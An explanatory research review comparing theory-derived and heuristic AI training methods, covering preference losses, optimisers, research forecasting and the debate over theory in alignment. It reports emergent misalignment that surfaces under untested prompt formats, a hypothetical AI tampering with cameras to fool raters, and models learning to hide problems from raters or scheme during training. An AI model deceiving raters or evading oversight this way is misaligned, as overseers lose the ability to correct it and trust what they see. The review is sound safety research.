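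Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in the reinforcement learning of its production models, where the model trains on its own responses and reasoning. To get closer to this setup, they trained GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers. Given the inoculation prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Similar but harmless prompts had no effect. Including reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

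Researchers are now trying to narrow the triggers. The method in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reduces accidental misbehaviour, but the model still misbehaves when a prompt explicitly asks for it. One variant ties the misbehaviour to a password, which would make it easier for a developer to block.

### Unequal trials

The heuristic methods have had much larger trials than the derived ones.

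| Method | Grade | Main tests | Known use in products | Largest gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ² penalty | derived | one chatbot, four simulated tasks | none | language agents that act over many steps |
| Prover-estimator debate | derived | mathematical proof | none | any training run |
| Assistance games | derived, heuristic solver | Minecraft, including a human study | none | language models, deception |
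| Constitutional AI | heuristic, derived losses | production models | Claude | scenarios outside the test suite |
| Deliberative alignment | heuristic | production models | OpenAI's o-series | separating the method from reasoning ability |
| Inoculation prompting | heuristic, later theory | small experiments, production training | Claude | unexpected triggers |

This difference in scale isn't evidence that the derived methods work less well. Constitutional AI, deliberative alignment and inoculation prompting mostly change the data and the prompts, so developers can add them to their existing training. An assistance game needs an accurate model of human behaviour, and debate needs a second trained system and a new source of reward. Of the derived methods, the χ² penalty would be the easiest to try, since for a chatbot it replaces one term in the objective, but the existing chatbot result gives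 developers little reason to switch. It is most promising for long tasks, where the theory predicts a larger benefit and there was one in simulations.

The heuristic methods have stronger evidence of an effect on real models, but most of that evidence covers behaviours that their designers thought to test. Dubiński and colleagues show that such tests can miss misaligned behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25% when they asked for the answers as a Python string. They also retested GPT-4.1 on a dataset that earlier researchers had judged harmless, in which users ask for insecure code for teaching. The model behaved well on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing a class.

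A derivation can suggest where to look for failures like these, but it can also point researchers to the wrong place, as the heavy-tail theorem did for current reward models. To compare derived and heuristic methods fairly, researchers would have to train the same model in the same exploitable environment with a χ² penalty, with inoculation prompting, and with neither. A separate team would need to choose the tests after training, including prompts that resemble the training data in ways the designers hadn't considered.

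## Whether researchers can predict which methods will work

If derivations help researchers choose methods, someone who studies a method's derivation before any training run should predict the results better than someone who doesn't. Alignment researchers have recorded few such predictions, but researchers in other parts of machine learning have been testing derived methods for longer.

### Derived methods elsewhere in machine learning

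The finding that no DPO variant significantly beat DPO had a precedent in image generation. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. The original loss came with a proof that, at its optimum, training minimises a divergence between real and generated images. In practice, its gradient nearly vanished whenever the second network was confident, so the inventors of GANs replaced it with a heuristic version in the 2014 paper that introduced the method. Other researchers later derived alternatives such as the Wasserstein GAN, which uses a distance that shrinks steadily as generated images approach real ones, while the original divergence stays constant until the two sets overlap. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2018) tuned seven kinds of GAN on four image datasets. Most reached similar scores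 with enough tuning and restarts, and none consistently beat the heuristic loss from 2014.

The optimiser Adam shows that a method can work even when its convergence proof is wrong. Adam divides each update by the square root of a running average of recent squared gradients. In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2018) found an error in the proof and constructed a simple problem on which Adam fails. For example, if the gradient is 3 on every third step and −1 on the other two, the average gradient is positive, so the parameter should fall. But if Adam's running average gives very little weight to older gradients, the large gradient is divided by a larger number than the small ones are. It moves the parameter down by about 1.05 times the learning rate, while the two small gradients move it up by a total of 1.73 times the learning rate, so the parameter rises. The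 proposed fix, AMSGrad, divides by the square root of the largest running average so far. This limits the total upward movement to 0.70 times the learning rate, and the parameter falls.

The repair made little difference to real training. Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021) compared fifteen optimisers, including AMSGrad, in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, and found that none consistently beat Adam. PyTorch includes AMSGrad but leaves it off by default. Later theorists showed that Adam gets close to a solution if its memory is long enough for the problem, which it usually is in practice.

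Batch normalisation succeeded despite a doubtful explanation. It rescales the inputs to each layer of a network using the mean and variance of the current batch. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced it in 2015 to stop those inputs from shifting during training, and matched the accuracy of an existing image classifier in one fourteenth of the steps. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested this explanation by adding noise after the normalisation, so that the inputs shifted more than in an ordinary network. The noisy networks still trained almost as well as normalised ones. They proposed instead that normalisation helps by making the loss smoother.

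Muon, an optimiser that Jordan and colleagues introduced in late 2024, is a more favourable case for theory. Bernstein and Newhouse had recently asked which small change to a weight matrix $W$ lowers the loss fastest if its spectral norm, the most it can stretch any input, is at most $\eta$. If the gradient has the singular value decomposition $G=U\Sigma V^\top$, the answer is

$$\Delta W=-\eta\,UV^\top$$

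This update keeps the gradient's directions but gives them all the same strength, even if their strengths in the gradient were 10, 1 and 0.1. Several developers of large models have since adopted Muon, including Moonshot for Kimi K2 and Z.ai for GLM-4.5.

Muon is only partly a derived method, however. Bernstein and Newhouse showed that Adam, without its running averages, follows from the same principle if the limit applies to the largest entry of the matrix instead, so choosing Muon over Adam requires a separate reason to prefer its limit. Muon also adds momentum, equalises the strengths only roughly to save time, and leaves some parameters to AdamW, a version of Adam. It became popular by winning public races to train small models quickly. Moonshot later reported that Muon needed about half as much computing as AdamW, but *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) found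 that it was only 1.4 times as fast as carefully tuned AdamW at 100 million parameters, and 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

People tend to remember these cases because the results were surprising, so they don't show how often predictions succeed. They do suggest why forecasting from a derivation is hard. The proofs about GANs and Adam identified real problems, but didn't show much about how those problems would matter once someone had tuned the alternatives.

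### Guessing which of two ideas won

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested how well a language model and human researchers could predict which of two research ideas would work better. They collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, removed the results from the descriptions, and asked which idea had performed better on more benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers. They also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), five for each of five topics, and took a majority vote as the human prediction.

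| Forecaster | Pairs | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned GPT-4.1 with search | full test set | 1,585 | 77.0% |
| Tuned GPT-4.1 with search | expert subset | 45 | 64.4% |
| Panels of five experts | expert subset | 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | expert subset | 45 | 60.0% |
| Tuned GPT-4.1 with search | unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% |

The panels predicted no better than chance. Each expert agreed with the panel's majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, so the experts seem to have shared few useful intuitions about these pairs. Wen and colleagues note that the 75% figure is similar to the agreement between conference reviewers.

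The sample is too small to show how large the model's lead is. The model got 29 of the 45 pairs right (95% interval about 50% to 77%), and the panels got 22 (about 35% to 63%). The experts spent only nine minutes on each pair and worked from summaries, while someone choosing a research project might spend weeks on a derivation or run a small pilot. But the scoring was stricter for the model, which had to give the same answer when the two ideas appeared in the opposite order.

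The unpublished set avoids published papers' bias towards successes. It came from an earlier study in which researchers spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea, whatever the result. The model got 21 of these 33 pairs right, but random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to name only the winner raised its score from about 51% to 77%, but it scored 48% when fine-tuned to write out its reasoning first. Wen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning used for training was unsound, since the model had generated it when it could barely do the task.

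A follow-up suggests that a small model can learn the task too. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (May 2026), Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public NLP leaderboards. A tuned model with 8 billion parameters got 77.1% of the test pairs right, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. As before, a model had to choose the same idea whichever order the pair was shown in, so independent guesses would score 25%. A consistent but arbitrary rule, such as always picking the idea whose description came first alphabetically, would score about 50%.

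The model may have achieved some of that success without forecasting. Mule and colleagues gave the training and test sets a similar spread of publication years, so the model may have learned about many of the test ideas and their results before fine-tuning. The leaderboards also compare methods from different papers, which may differ in age, model size and tuning. On the pairs that Wen and colleagues had collected, the best fine-tuned version scored 67.5%. On leaderboards outside NLP with papers from 2024 or later, no version scored above 49.1%, no better than the alphabetical rule.

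Reasoning helped more in this study, but the written reasoning was not always informative. One version trained with Dr. GRPO scored 71.4% on the main test, but its written justifications shrank during training until they often contained little more than the claim that one idea was newer, even though the descriptions included no dates.

### Judging proposals and designing experiments

Other benchmarks test whether models share researchers' judgement. For *TASTE*, which Anthropic released in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals that a model had written. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher strongly preferred one over the other. Other researchers agreed with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time, while the best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

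Nobody carried out the proposals, so the 77% doesn't measure how often researchers were right. The raw data give a better idea of how uncertain they were. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed on which was better only 53% of the time. If one proposal in each pair was better and the researchers made independent errors, 53% agreement would mean each was right about 62% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% only after pairs of researchers had talked and Baig and colleagues had kept only the most confident judgements. People can also agree because they share a mistaken belief, for instance that elegant proposals work.

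*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares models' proposals with what researchers later published. This tests whether models can anticipate a field's interests, which may include methods that turn out not to work.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the results of experiments proposed by models and 24 human experts. The participants worked on eight open-ended tasks, such as curating training data and aligning a model against adversarial prompts. A separate coding model ran the experiments, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less compute than the best expert attempt to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

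This skill depends heavily on learning from results along the way. The strongest human participants measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Neither people nor models relied on new principles. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions and found that none contained a component absent from the literature. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined existing components, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% changed a component.

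In a separate test of prediction, models read the description of an experiment and the scores of earlier experiments in the same run, then predicted its score. Repeating the previous score gave an average error of 0.61 times the typical change between experiments, and unavoidable noise keeps the lowest possible error at 0.21 or higher. The latest models had closed about half of the gap between those two figures. Their predictions were therefore well short of the best possible even with scores from closely related experiments, which researchers deriving a new loss usually don't have.

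### Searching for losses automatically

Researchers can avoid having to predict which loss will work by trying many and keeping the best. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to propose the losses. GPT-4 received several known losses as code, with their scores, and wrote a new one. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the new loss, tested the model on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4, and added the score to the prompt for the next attempt. They tried about 100 losses this way.

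The search kept DPO's gap between the two log-ratios and changed only the function applied to it. With $z=\beta h(y_w)-\beta h(y_l)$, the loss that Lu and colleagues named DiscoPOP is

$$f(z)=\big(1-\sigma(z/\tau)\big)\log(1+e^{-z})+\sigma(z/\tau)\,e^{-z},\qquad \tau=0.05$$

This loss is close to DPO's logistic loss for pairs that the policy ranks badly and close to an exponential for pairs that it ranks well. In between, it has a bump that nobody would be likely to derive. The loss rises from 0.79 at $z=-0.12$ to 0.85 at zero and 0.88 at $z=0.07$, then falls again. Every pair starts at zero, where lowering the loss means making the rejected response *more* likely relative to the preferred one. Presumably random variation and updates from other pairs carry enough pairs over the bump.

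Lu and colleagues noticed the bump after the search and suggested that it might introduce useful randomness or a helpful order of learning, but they didn't test either explanation. However, the formula does help to explain why a model they trained at $\beta=0.01$ to write positive film reviews wrote mostly negative ones. At that setting, a pair has to shift about 1,100-fold towards the preferred response before the loss starts pushing the model in the right direction, compared with fourfold at the $\beta=0.05$ used in the search.

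The table compares some of the discovered losses with hand-designed ones. The last two columns give length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 for conversation and against human-preferred summaries for summarisation.

| Loss | MT-Bench, used in the search | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.89 | 12.8 | 82.8 |
| DPO, publicly released model | 7.81 | 14.7 | – |
| SLiC | 7.88 | 13.2 | 63.4 |
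| KTO, pairwise version | 7.60 | 13.6 | 80.3 |
| DiscoPOP | 7.92 | 14.8 | 81.9 |
| DBAQL, another discovered loss | 7.98 | 11.4 | 78.7 |

DiscoPOP beat the researchers' own DPO run by two points on AlpacaEval 2 but only matched the publicly released DPO model, so its advantage is no larger than the difference between two DPO runs. DBAQL scored best in the search but did worse than DPO on both other tests, as one would expect if the best of 100 losses had won partly by luck. Lu and colleagues also chose DiscoPOP from the discovered losses because it did well on the later tests, which makes those tests less independent.

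Later searches tried different ways of representing a method. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) describes learning a loss on simulated robots and transferring it to language models. In 2025, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a neural network as the update rule. The network beat hand-designed rules on Atari games, but it has no short formula that anyone could derive or explain.

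By 2026, language models were also revising reinforcement learning algorithms. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write 63 variants of GRPO and tested each by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The best variant raised a weighted average over six benchmarks from 47.8 to 52.5. About 70% of that gain came from one competition, AIME 2025, where the number of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 8 to 13 out of 30. The search also used this average to select variants, so the best score is probably inflated.

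The search produced an explanation for each change, and one of the main explanations doesn't survive a check of the algebra. It credits part of the gain to replacing the measured spread of rewards with an "analytic" one:

$$\sqrt{\tfrac1G\sum_i r_i^2-\Big(\tfrac1G\sum_i r_i\Big)^2}$$

The new formula is another way to write the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which GRPO already uses. The variant was developed from one that used the spread of the whole batch, so the formula restored GRPO's original division, apart from a minimum value. Any real gain over GRPO must have come from that minimum, from the stricter answer-format rules introduced with it, or from other changes. Xia and colleagues do say readers should treat the explanations as hypotheses.

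Their records also show how hard it is to tell which methods are worth developing. In each of 21 rounds, the search kept three variants to build on. The highest-scoring of the three produced the best descendant in 10 rounds, compared with the 7 expected by chance.

In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger search of about 300 rounds. Ten of the resulting algorithms beat GRPO in the exploratory runs, and three also beat it with a 14-billion-parameter model, by as much as 12.5 points on one benchmark. Their system starts with a library of findings from human research, which helped it improve faster early on. That suggests prior knowledge is useful for choosing what to try, though the library includes practical advice and known failures as well as theory.

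Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, found that discovered algorithms often did worse on held-out datasets than on the datasets used to find them. Repeating a search independently is one way to separate a real mechanism from luck. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which evolved three standard reinforcement learning algorithms outside language modelling, reports that separate searches repeatedly produced similar components, such as losses that adapt to outliers.

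Theory can also narrow a search without identifying the best method. In *AutoPref*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for preference losses for routing and scheduling problems. Before training with a candidate, they checked that swapping the preferred and rejected solutions reversed the direction of its gradient, and that rescaling all the costs left the loss unchanged. The losses that passed and then did best in short training runs beat the strongest hand-designed ones at every problem size tested. However, a strict check could also discard a loss that works, since DiscoPOP fails the swap test for pairs near the edges of the bump in its loss.

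### An experiment that would isolate the derivation

None of these studies tests whether a theoretical motivation predicts success. Wen and colleagues came closest when they checked for bias. Their model was right 79.7% of the time when the winning idea relied more on advanced mathematics than the loser, and 73.8% of the time otherwise. They also report that mathematically complex but ineffective ideas often misled human experts. But these results measure how forecasters react to mathematics, and a method can contain a lot of mathematics without being derived from an objective.

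For a direct test, researchers could ask a language model for several hundred preference losses, requiring a randomly chosen half to follow from a stated objective and allowing any plausible reason for the rest. Experts who hadn't seen any results would check the derivations and pair each derived loss with a heuristic one that has the same inputs and number of adjustable settings. A separate team would tune every loss equally and test it on new seeds, measuring honesty and safety as well as chat scores.

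Forecasters would predict which method in each pair would do better before training began. Some would see only the formulas, some would also see the genuine derivations, and some would see arguments of the same length with a hidden error. If genuine derivations improved the forecasts and faulty ones didn't, the forecasters would be learning something from the mathematics and not just reacting to its presence.

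The amount of computing required explains why nobody has run this test. If derived losses won 60% of the time, researchers would need about 200 pairs of losses for an 80% chance of detecting the advantage. They would need nearly 800 if derived losses won 55% of the time. Gorbatovski and colleagues used about 81 GPU-days per loss, and at that rate 200 pairs would take about 90 years on a single GPU. Smaller models would take less computing, but rankings of losses can change with model size.

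A first study could use the loss functions that automated searches have already used to train models. The records of those searches include failures that published papers leave out. Experts could judge whether the derivation stated for each loss is sound, without seeing the loss's score, and then check whether the losses with sound derivations performed better. The result would be only a correlation, and it would apply to derivations written by a language model, but the study would require almost no new training.

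## How much weight to give a derivation when choosing research

Researchers have to choose projects without knowing how well derivations predict success. They rely on research taste. LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers publish, defines this on its *Research Taste* page as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. Part of taste is knowing how far to trust a clean derivation. Machine learning researchers publicly debated this several years before InstructGPT.

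### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google said in an award speech at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). Rahimi complained that researchers relied on more and more tricks that worked well but that nobody really understood.

Yann LeCun of Facebook thought the comparison was insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions nearly always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also argued that insisting on theory could do harm. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years, despite good results, because nobody could guarantee that training would converge. They worked instead on methods they could prove things about, which LeCun compared to looking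 under a street light for car keys lost somewhere else.

The two sides disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical approaches are important and wrote that "math for math's sake won't help". Rahimi and Recht explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments. They wanted researchers to run small controlled experiments and prove simple theorems, instead of changing things until a benchmark score went up.

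The addendum also suggests why a new derived method can look worse than it is. Practitioners adjust their networks until the usual optimisers can train them, so a better optimiser may give worse results on those networks. Preference losses could have a similar problem, since many settings and datasets were chosen with DPO in mind. Heuristic losses can be hurt in the same way, as SimPO's poor result with a β suited to DPO shows.

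LeCun's historical examples are all inventions whose users could see whether they worked. People could tell that a steam engine had stopped without knowing thermodynamics. It can be harder to tell whether alignment training has worked, because a model that has learned to mislead its raters may look like a success.

### Decorative mathematics

Some derivations have little to do with the method they accompany. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) call this "mathiness" in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, borrowing the term from the economist Paul Romer. They apply it to papers that mix up formal and informal claims, so that vague definitions hide problems in the theory and apparent technical depth makes weak arguments seem stronger.

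Some papers include a theorem that doesn't support their main claim. Lipton and Steinhardt give an example from Steinhardt's own work, which discussed "staged strong Doeblin chains" that had little relevance to the proposed algorithm. Another example is the convergence theorem for Adam. It covered only convex problems, in which every local minimum is also a global one, but the paper was mainly about non-convex problems such as training neural networks. The theorem's proof was also incorrect, but even a correct proof would have been weak support for Adam.

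Reviewers encourage researchers to add math for show. Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague advised him to add equations to a paper because they tend to convince reviewers of its depth, even when they are hard to follow. Researchers also cite theory to make heuristic methods look better supported. Lipton and Steinhardt give the example of the "no free lunch" theorem, which people often cite to justify methods without guarantees, although it doesn't rule out methods that have them.

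### Experiment first

*Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (Perez, 2024) argues in detail for starting with experiments. Its central rule, taken from Steinhardt, is to "reduce uncertainty at the fastest possible rate". A single message to a chatbot can sometimes answer a question, so Ethan Perez, who works at Anthropic, recommends trying the quickest version of an idea first. Perez suggests sending 10 to 100 messages to existing models, then adding worked examples to the prompt, then sampling many responses and keeping the best, and then trying supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning is generally a last resort.

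A researcher can also test a reward with little compute by sampling many responses and looking at which ones it scores highest. This can reveal a flaw in the reward before any training. Perez also recommends keeping frequent experiments under about 16 hours, so that they can run overnight and the researcher can plan the next one in the morning.

When judging collaborators on highly experimental language model research, Perez gives 70% of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly and 20% to choosing a direction, but says the weights vary with a person's role. Lawrence Chan gives similar advice in the title of a post listed on the LessWrong page on taste, which says to touch reality as soon as possible. A proof can do this as well as an experiment can, if the definitions are precise enough that the expected theorem could turn out to be false.

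On this view, a derivation is worth doing if it answers a question faster than a trial would. An afternoon of algebra is preferable to the 81 GPU-days per loss that Gorbatovski and colleagues needed, but not to an hour of prompting.

Researchers who experiment first can find it hard to learn from failures. One person replying to *Tips for empirical alignment research* argues that researchers gain little general knowledge from one failed idea, so they should try many different ideas quickly. A new loss might fail because of the learning rate, the data or a bug. A derivation can help by predicting which fixes should make the method work and which should make no difference.

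### Theory as a filter

Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment team, uses theory to reject training methods. In *My research methodology* (2021), he describes alternating between thinking of a method and thinking of a plausible story in which it produces a model that strategically deceives people and resists correction. One such story is enough for him to rule the method out, even if nobody knows how likely it is.

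For example, suppose an AI predicts what cameras will show after each possible plan, and people rate the predicted videos. If the AI understands the world better than the raters do, it may find a plan that tampers with the cameras in a way the raters can't detect. The predicted video then shows a fake outcome that people rate higher than any real one. Christiano concludes that human feedback alone can't handle the worst plausible case.

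The stories need checking too. In another, a model simulates the world in terms of atoms, and people can't extract the facts they care about from the simulation. Christiano realised that such a simulation was impossible, because it would have to include the computer running it. But the problem also arises in a more realistic version, in which the model reasons partly in familiar terms and partly in terms that people don't understand.

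Christiano estimated a 25% to 50% chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story, and hoped that an unsuccessful search would at least identify the hardest cases. Even a successful search would not prove the method safe. He expected the applied work that followed to outweigh the theoretical work by orders of magnitude, and thought there was a good chance, perhaps 50%, that no big theoretical insights were coming.

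Cryptography is a partial precedent. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a cryptography teacher's response to the alchemy dispute, compares cryptography before Claude Shannon, and before Diffie and Hellman, to alchemy. According to Christiano, modern cryptographers began with informal stories about how somebody might learn a secret and gradually turned them into exact definitions. Alignment researchers don't yet have such definitions, so a lot depends on which stories count as plausible. When a reader asked about this, Christiano replied that a story is basically plausible until proven implausible.

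Rejecting every method just because we can imagine it failing would be a poor way to choose a loss for a chatbot. It would rule out DPO, which is widely used, because of cases like Gopalan and colleagues' three-response example. Such a strict filter makes more sense when a single failure would be unacceptable.

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is sceptical of Christiano's later, more mathematical work. It argues that basically all progress in deep learning has been empirical, often through "dumb hacks and intuitions", and expects the same of alignment. This is a reasonable objection to relying on theory to find a solution, but a weaker objection to using theory to reject one, since a hack can also have a failure story.

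### Theory as diagnosis

A derivation may be more useful for explaining failures than for predicting which method will work best. Rahimi and Recht come close to this view when they ask for simple theorems and simple experiments, and the record for language models mostly supports it. Researchers used algebra to find GRPO's length bias and the misdirected KL penalty, and Razin and colleagues' score predicted likelihood displacement. IPO's derivation correctly identified a weakness in DPO but wrongly predicted which loss would perform better.

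This difference arises because a researcher can show that a method can fail by finding one case in which an assumption breaks. Showing that the method will beat its rivals requires assumptions about the data, the network, the optimiser and the rivals to all hold at once. If five independent assumptions each have an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only about a third.

A derivation can correctly identify a flaw that matters little in practice. AMSGrad fixed a real flaw in Adam but didn't consistently outperform it, and Ai2 avoided DPO's overfitting by stopping training early. Finding a flaw on paper is a good reason to test the affected component, which usually takes fewer resources than comparing whole methods and can show whether the flaw matters.

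### Theory as necessity

Some researchers argue that alignment needs theory because trial and error will be unavailable when it matters most. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) argues that people will probably survive if this method works for advanced AI, so research to reduce extinction risk should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't.

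It can fail because a developer's training hides problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop their code from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while customers have the same trouble as before. Wentworth thinks RLHF is similar because it rewards a model for whatever looks good to a person, which fixes some problems and makes the rest harder to see.

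Trial and error can also fail because nobody knows what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, a model designs a cheap fusion generator that works as promised. The user never asks whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb, and testing it as a generator wouldn't show whether they could. In a real case, leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test would have had to run for decades to reveal the harm.

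Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, makes a related argument for that field, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they behave. Altair wants to understand powerful agents that don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for an experiment. Experiments on existing models wouldn't help, because those models don't show the behaviour in question. Altair compares the work to the theory of computation, much of which people worked out before they built computers, and to the work of the nuclear physicists who got the first reactions and detonations mostly right on the first try.

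One reader of Altair's post objects that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger amount that didn't. Computation may be a rare example of an intuitive idea with a neat formal definition, and agency may not have one. The reader also asks why the theory can't make predictions about people and current models, which are at least partly agents. If it can't predict either, there is little reason to trust it about the first dangerous system. Another reader answers that most experiments don't produce anything useful either, and that thought experiments and mathematics have produced some of the most important ideas in science. That is a reason to use theory as a source of ideas, but the physicists and engineers who used those ideas also tested them.

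Christiano (2022) accepts part of the argument from necessity. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a response to the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he rejects the claim that they can't learn anything from experiments and failures before then, since researchers can learn a lot from toy models of alignment failures and from ordinary trial and error.

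*All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* (2026) points out that theories have to generalise to superintelligent AI just as experimental results do, because theorists' observations don't include it either. It recommends that developers make each model only slightly more powerful than the last, and that theorists predict what will happen when a model gains a particular ability. Over time, these predictions would form a record that others could check.

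The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also wants theory that makes predictions about training. Its Alignment Project describes research that would forecast when a model is likely to start scheming, so that developers could intervene during training. It argues that without such a theory, people are essentially building artificial general intelligence by trial and error. Unlike Altair's approach, this research would benefit from experiments on today's models.

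### What a small advantage is worth

These positions conflict less once the cost of a trial is clear. Suppose 10% of candidate methods succeed. Suppose also that 60% of the successful methods have a derivation, compared with 40% of the unsuccessful ones. A derivation then multiplies the odds of success by $0.6/0.4=1.5$:

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times1.5=\frac16,\qquad \frac{1/6}{1+1/6}=\frac17\approx14\%$$

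A method without a derivation has about a 7% chance of working. If authors added a derivation to every paper to please reviewers, both the 60% and the 40% would rise to 100%, the ratio would fall to one, and readers could no longer use the presence of a derivation to predict whether a method works.

The figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the true ratio. Li's comparison of preference losses allows a very rough estimate. Of the 19 variants, 11 had a higher average than DPO, and six of those count as derived under the grouping used earlier. Of the eight that did worse, two were derived. The ratio of those two shares is about 2.2, but with so few methods the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 8, so derivations could be useless or even a bad sign. Most of the differences in score could also be noise.

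With a ratio of 1.5 and a large pool of candidates, someone testing methods in random order would need ten trials on average to find one that works, compared with seven if they tested the derived methods first. If a trial takes an hour on one GPU, testing the derived methods first saves three hours. Most people need longer than that to read three derivations carefully, so it makes sense to test everything.

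The result of a short trial also soon outweighs the derivation. Suppose a pilot run passes 80% of the methods that work and 20% of those that don't, and that its errors don't depend on whether a method has a derivation. The chances of success are then as follows.

| Method | Before the pilot | After passing | After failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a derivation | 14% | 40% | 4% |
| Without a derivation | 7% | 23% | 2% |

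A heuristic method that passed is nearly six times as likely to work as a derived one that failed. A researcher who keeps working on the derived method because its mathematics is attractive gives the derivation far too much weight.

The order matters more when each trial takes a lot of compute. In the ScaleRL study, removing a single component from the recipe took 16,000 GPU-hours, so avoiding three such runs would save 48,000. A team with compute for only three full trials has a 27% chance of at least one success if it picks methods at random, 37% if it picks derived methods, and 78% if it picks derived methods that passed the pilot. The team should therefore run pilots first and use derivations to choose among the methods that pass. Since the ranking of methods can change with model size, a pilot may be less reliable than this one, and the derivation should then get relatively more weight.

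Methods can also differ in how much they cost to test, so it is better to start with the one whose chance of success divided by its cost is higher. In this example, a derived method should go first unless its trial costs more than about twice as much. Debate and assistance games need new training systems, so their trials could easily cost more than that, even if their derivations are good.

When no trial is possible, the method with the derivation still ranks first, but no later result will correct a mistake. A method with a 14% chance of working has an 86% chance of failing. To go from 10% to 90% confidence, a developer would need evidence that multiplies the odds by 81. If each argument multiplied the odds by 1.5, that would take eleven independent arguments, and arguments about the same method usually share assumptions. If the alternative is to wait, an advantage of this size is a reason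 to study the method further, but not nearly enough reason to deploy it.

### Why a benchmark ratio may not carry over

It would be a mistake to measure the ratio for chat and mathematics scores and then apply it to a system that nobody can safely test. There are several reasons for this, and they would not all shift the ratio in the same direction.

A method succeeds on a benchmark if it raises the score, but for a dangerous system it succeeds if the model behaves well in situations the developer can't observe. A rising score may then mean that the model has learned to hide its problems, so a correct derivation showing that a method maximises the score could count against that method.

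The assumptions may also hold in one setting but not the other. Training on human feedback relies on people being able to recognise a good response. They roughly can for a short summary, but they may not be able to for a plan that depends on knowledge they don't have. Benchmark results collected while the assumption held would not reveal this problem.

Derived methods succeed on benchmarks partly because researchers repaired them after seeing them fail. With DPO, for example, they added supervised losses and found suitable learning rates. Any ratio estimated from tuned methods includes the benefit of such repairs, which a method that had to work the first time wouldn't have.

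Derivations may also matter more where nobody can run a trial. Much of the record of heuristic methods comes from people keeping whatever worked, and they can't do that when they can't see failures. If the base rate fell from 10% to 2%, a ratio of 1.5 would raise the chance of success only to 3%, while a ratio of ten would raise it to 17%. Measuring either number would require the trials that developers can't run. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* makes the point with an imaginary space agency that builds rockets out of wood. It has moved from maple to oak and reports good progress, but it has no theory of what material would survive rocket fuel.

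### Questions to ask of a derivation

Knowing what a derivation assumes tells a researcher more than knowing that a method has one. A good place to start is finding which assumption fails first as conditions move from the paper to real training. For DPO, that assumption is coverage, and a developer can watch for the result by tracking the probability of preferred responses. An assumption is more worrying if its failure produces no such warning sign. One example is the assumption that raters can spot a bad plan, because if they can't, their ratings of bad plans would stay high.

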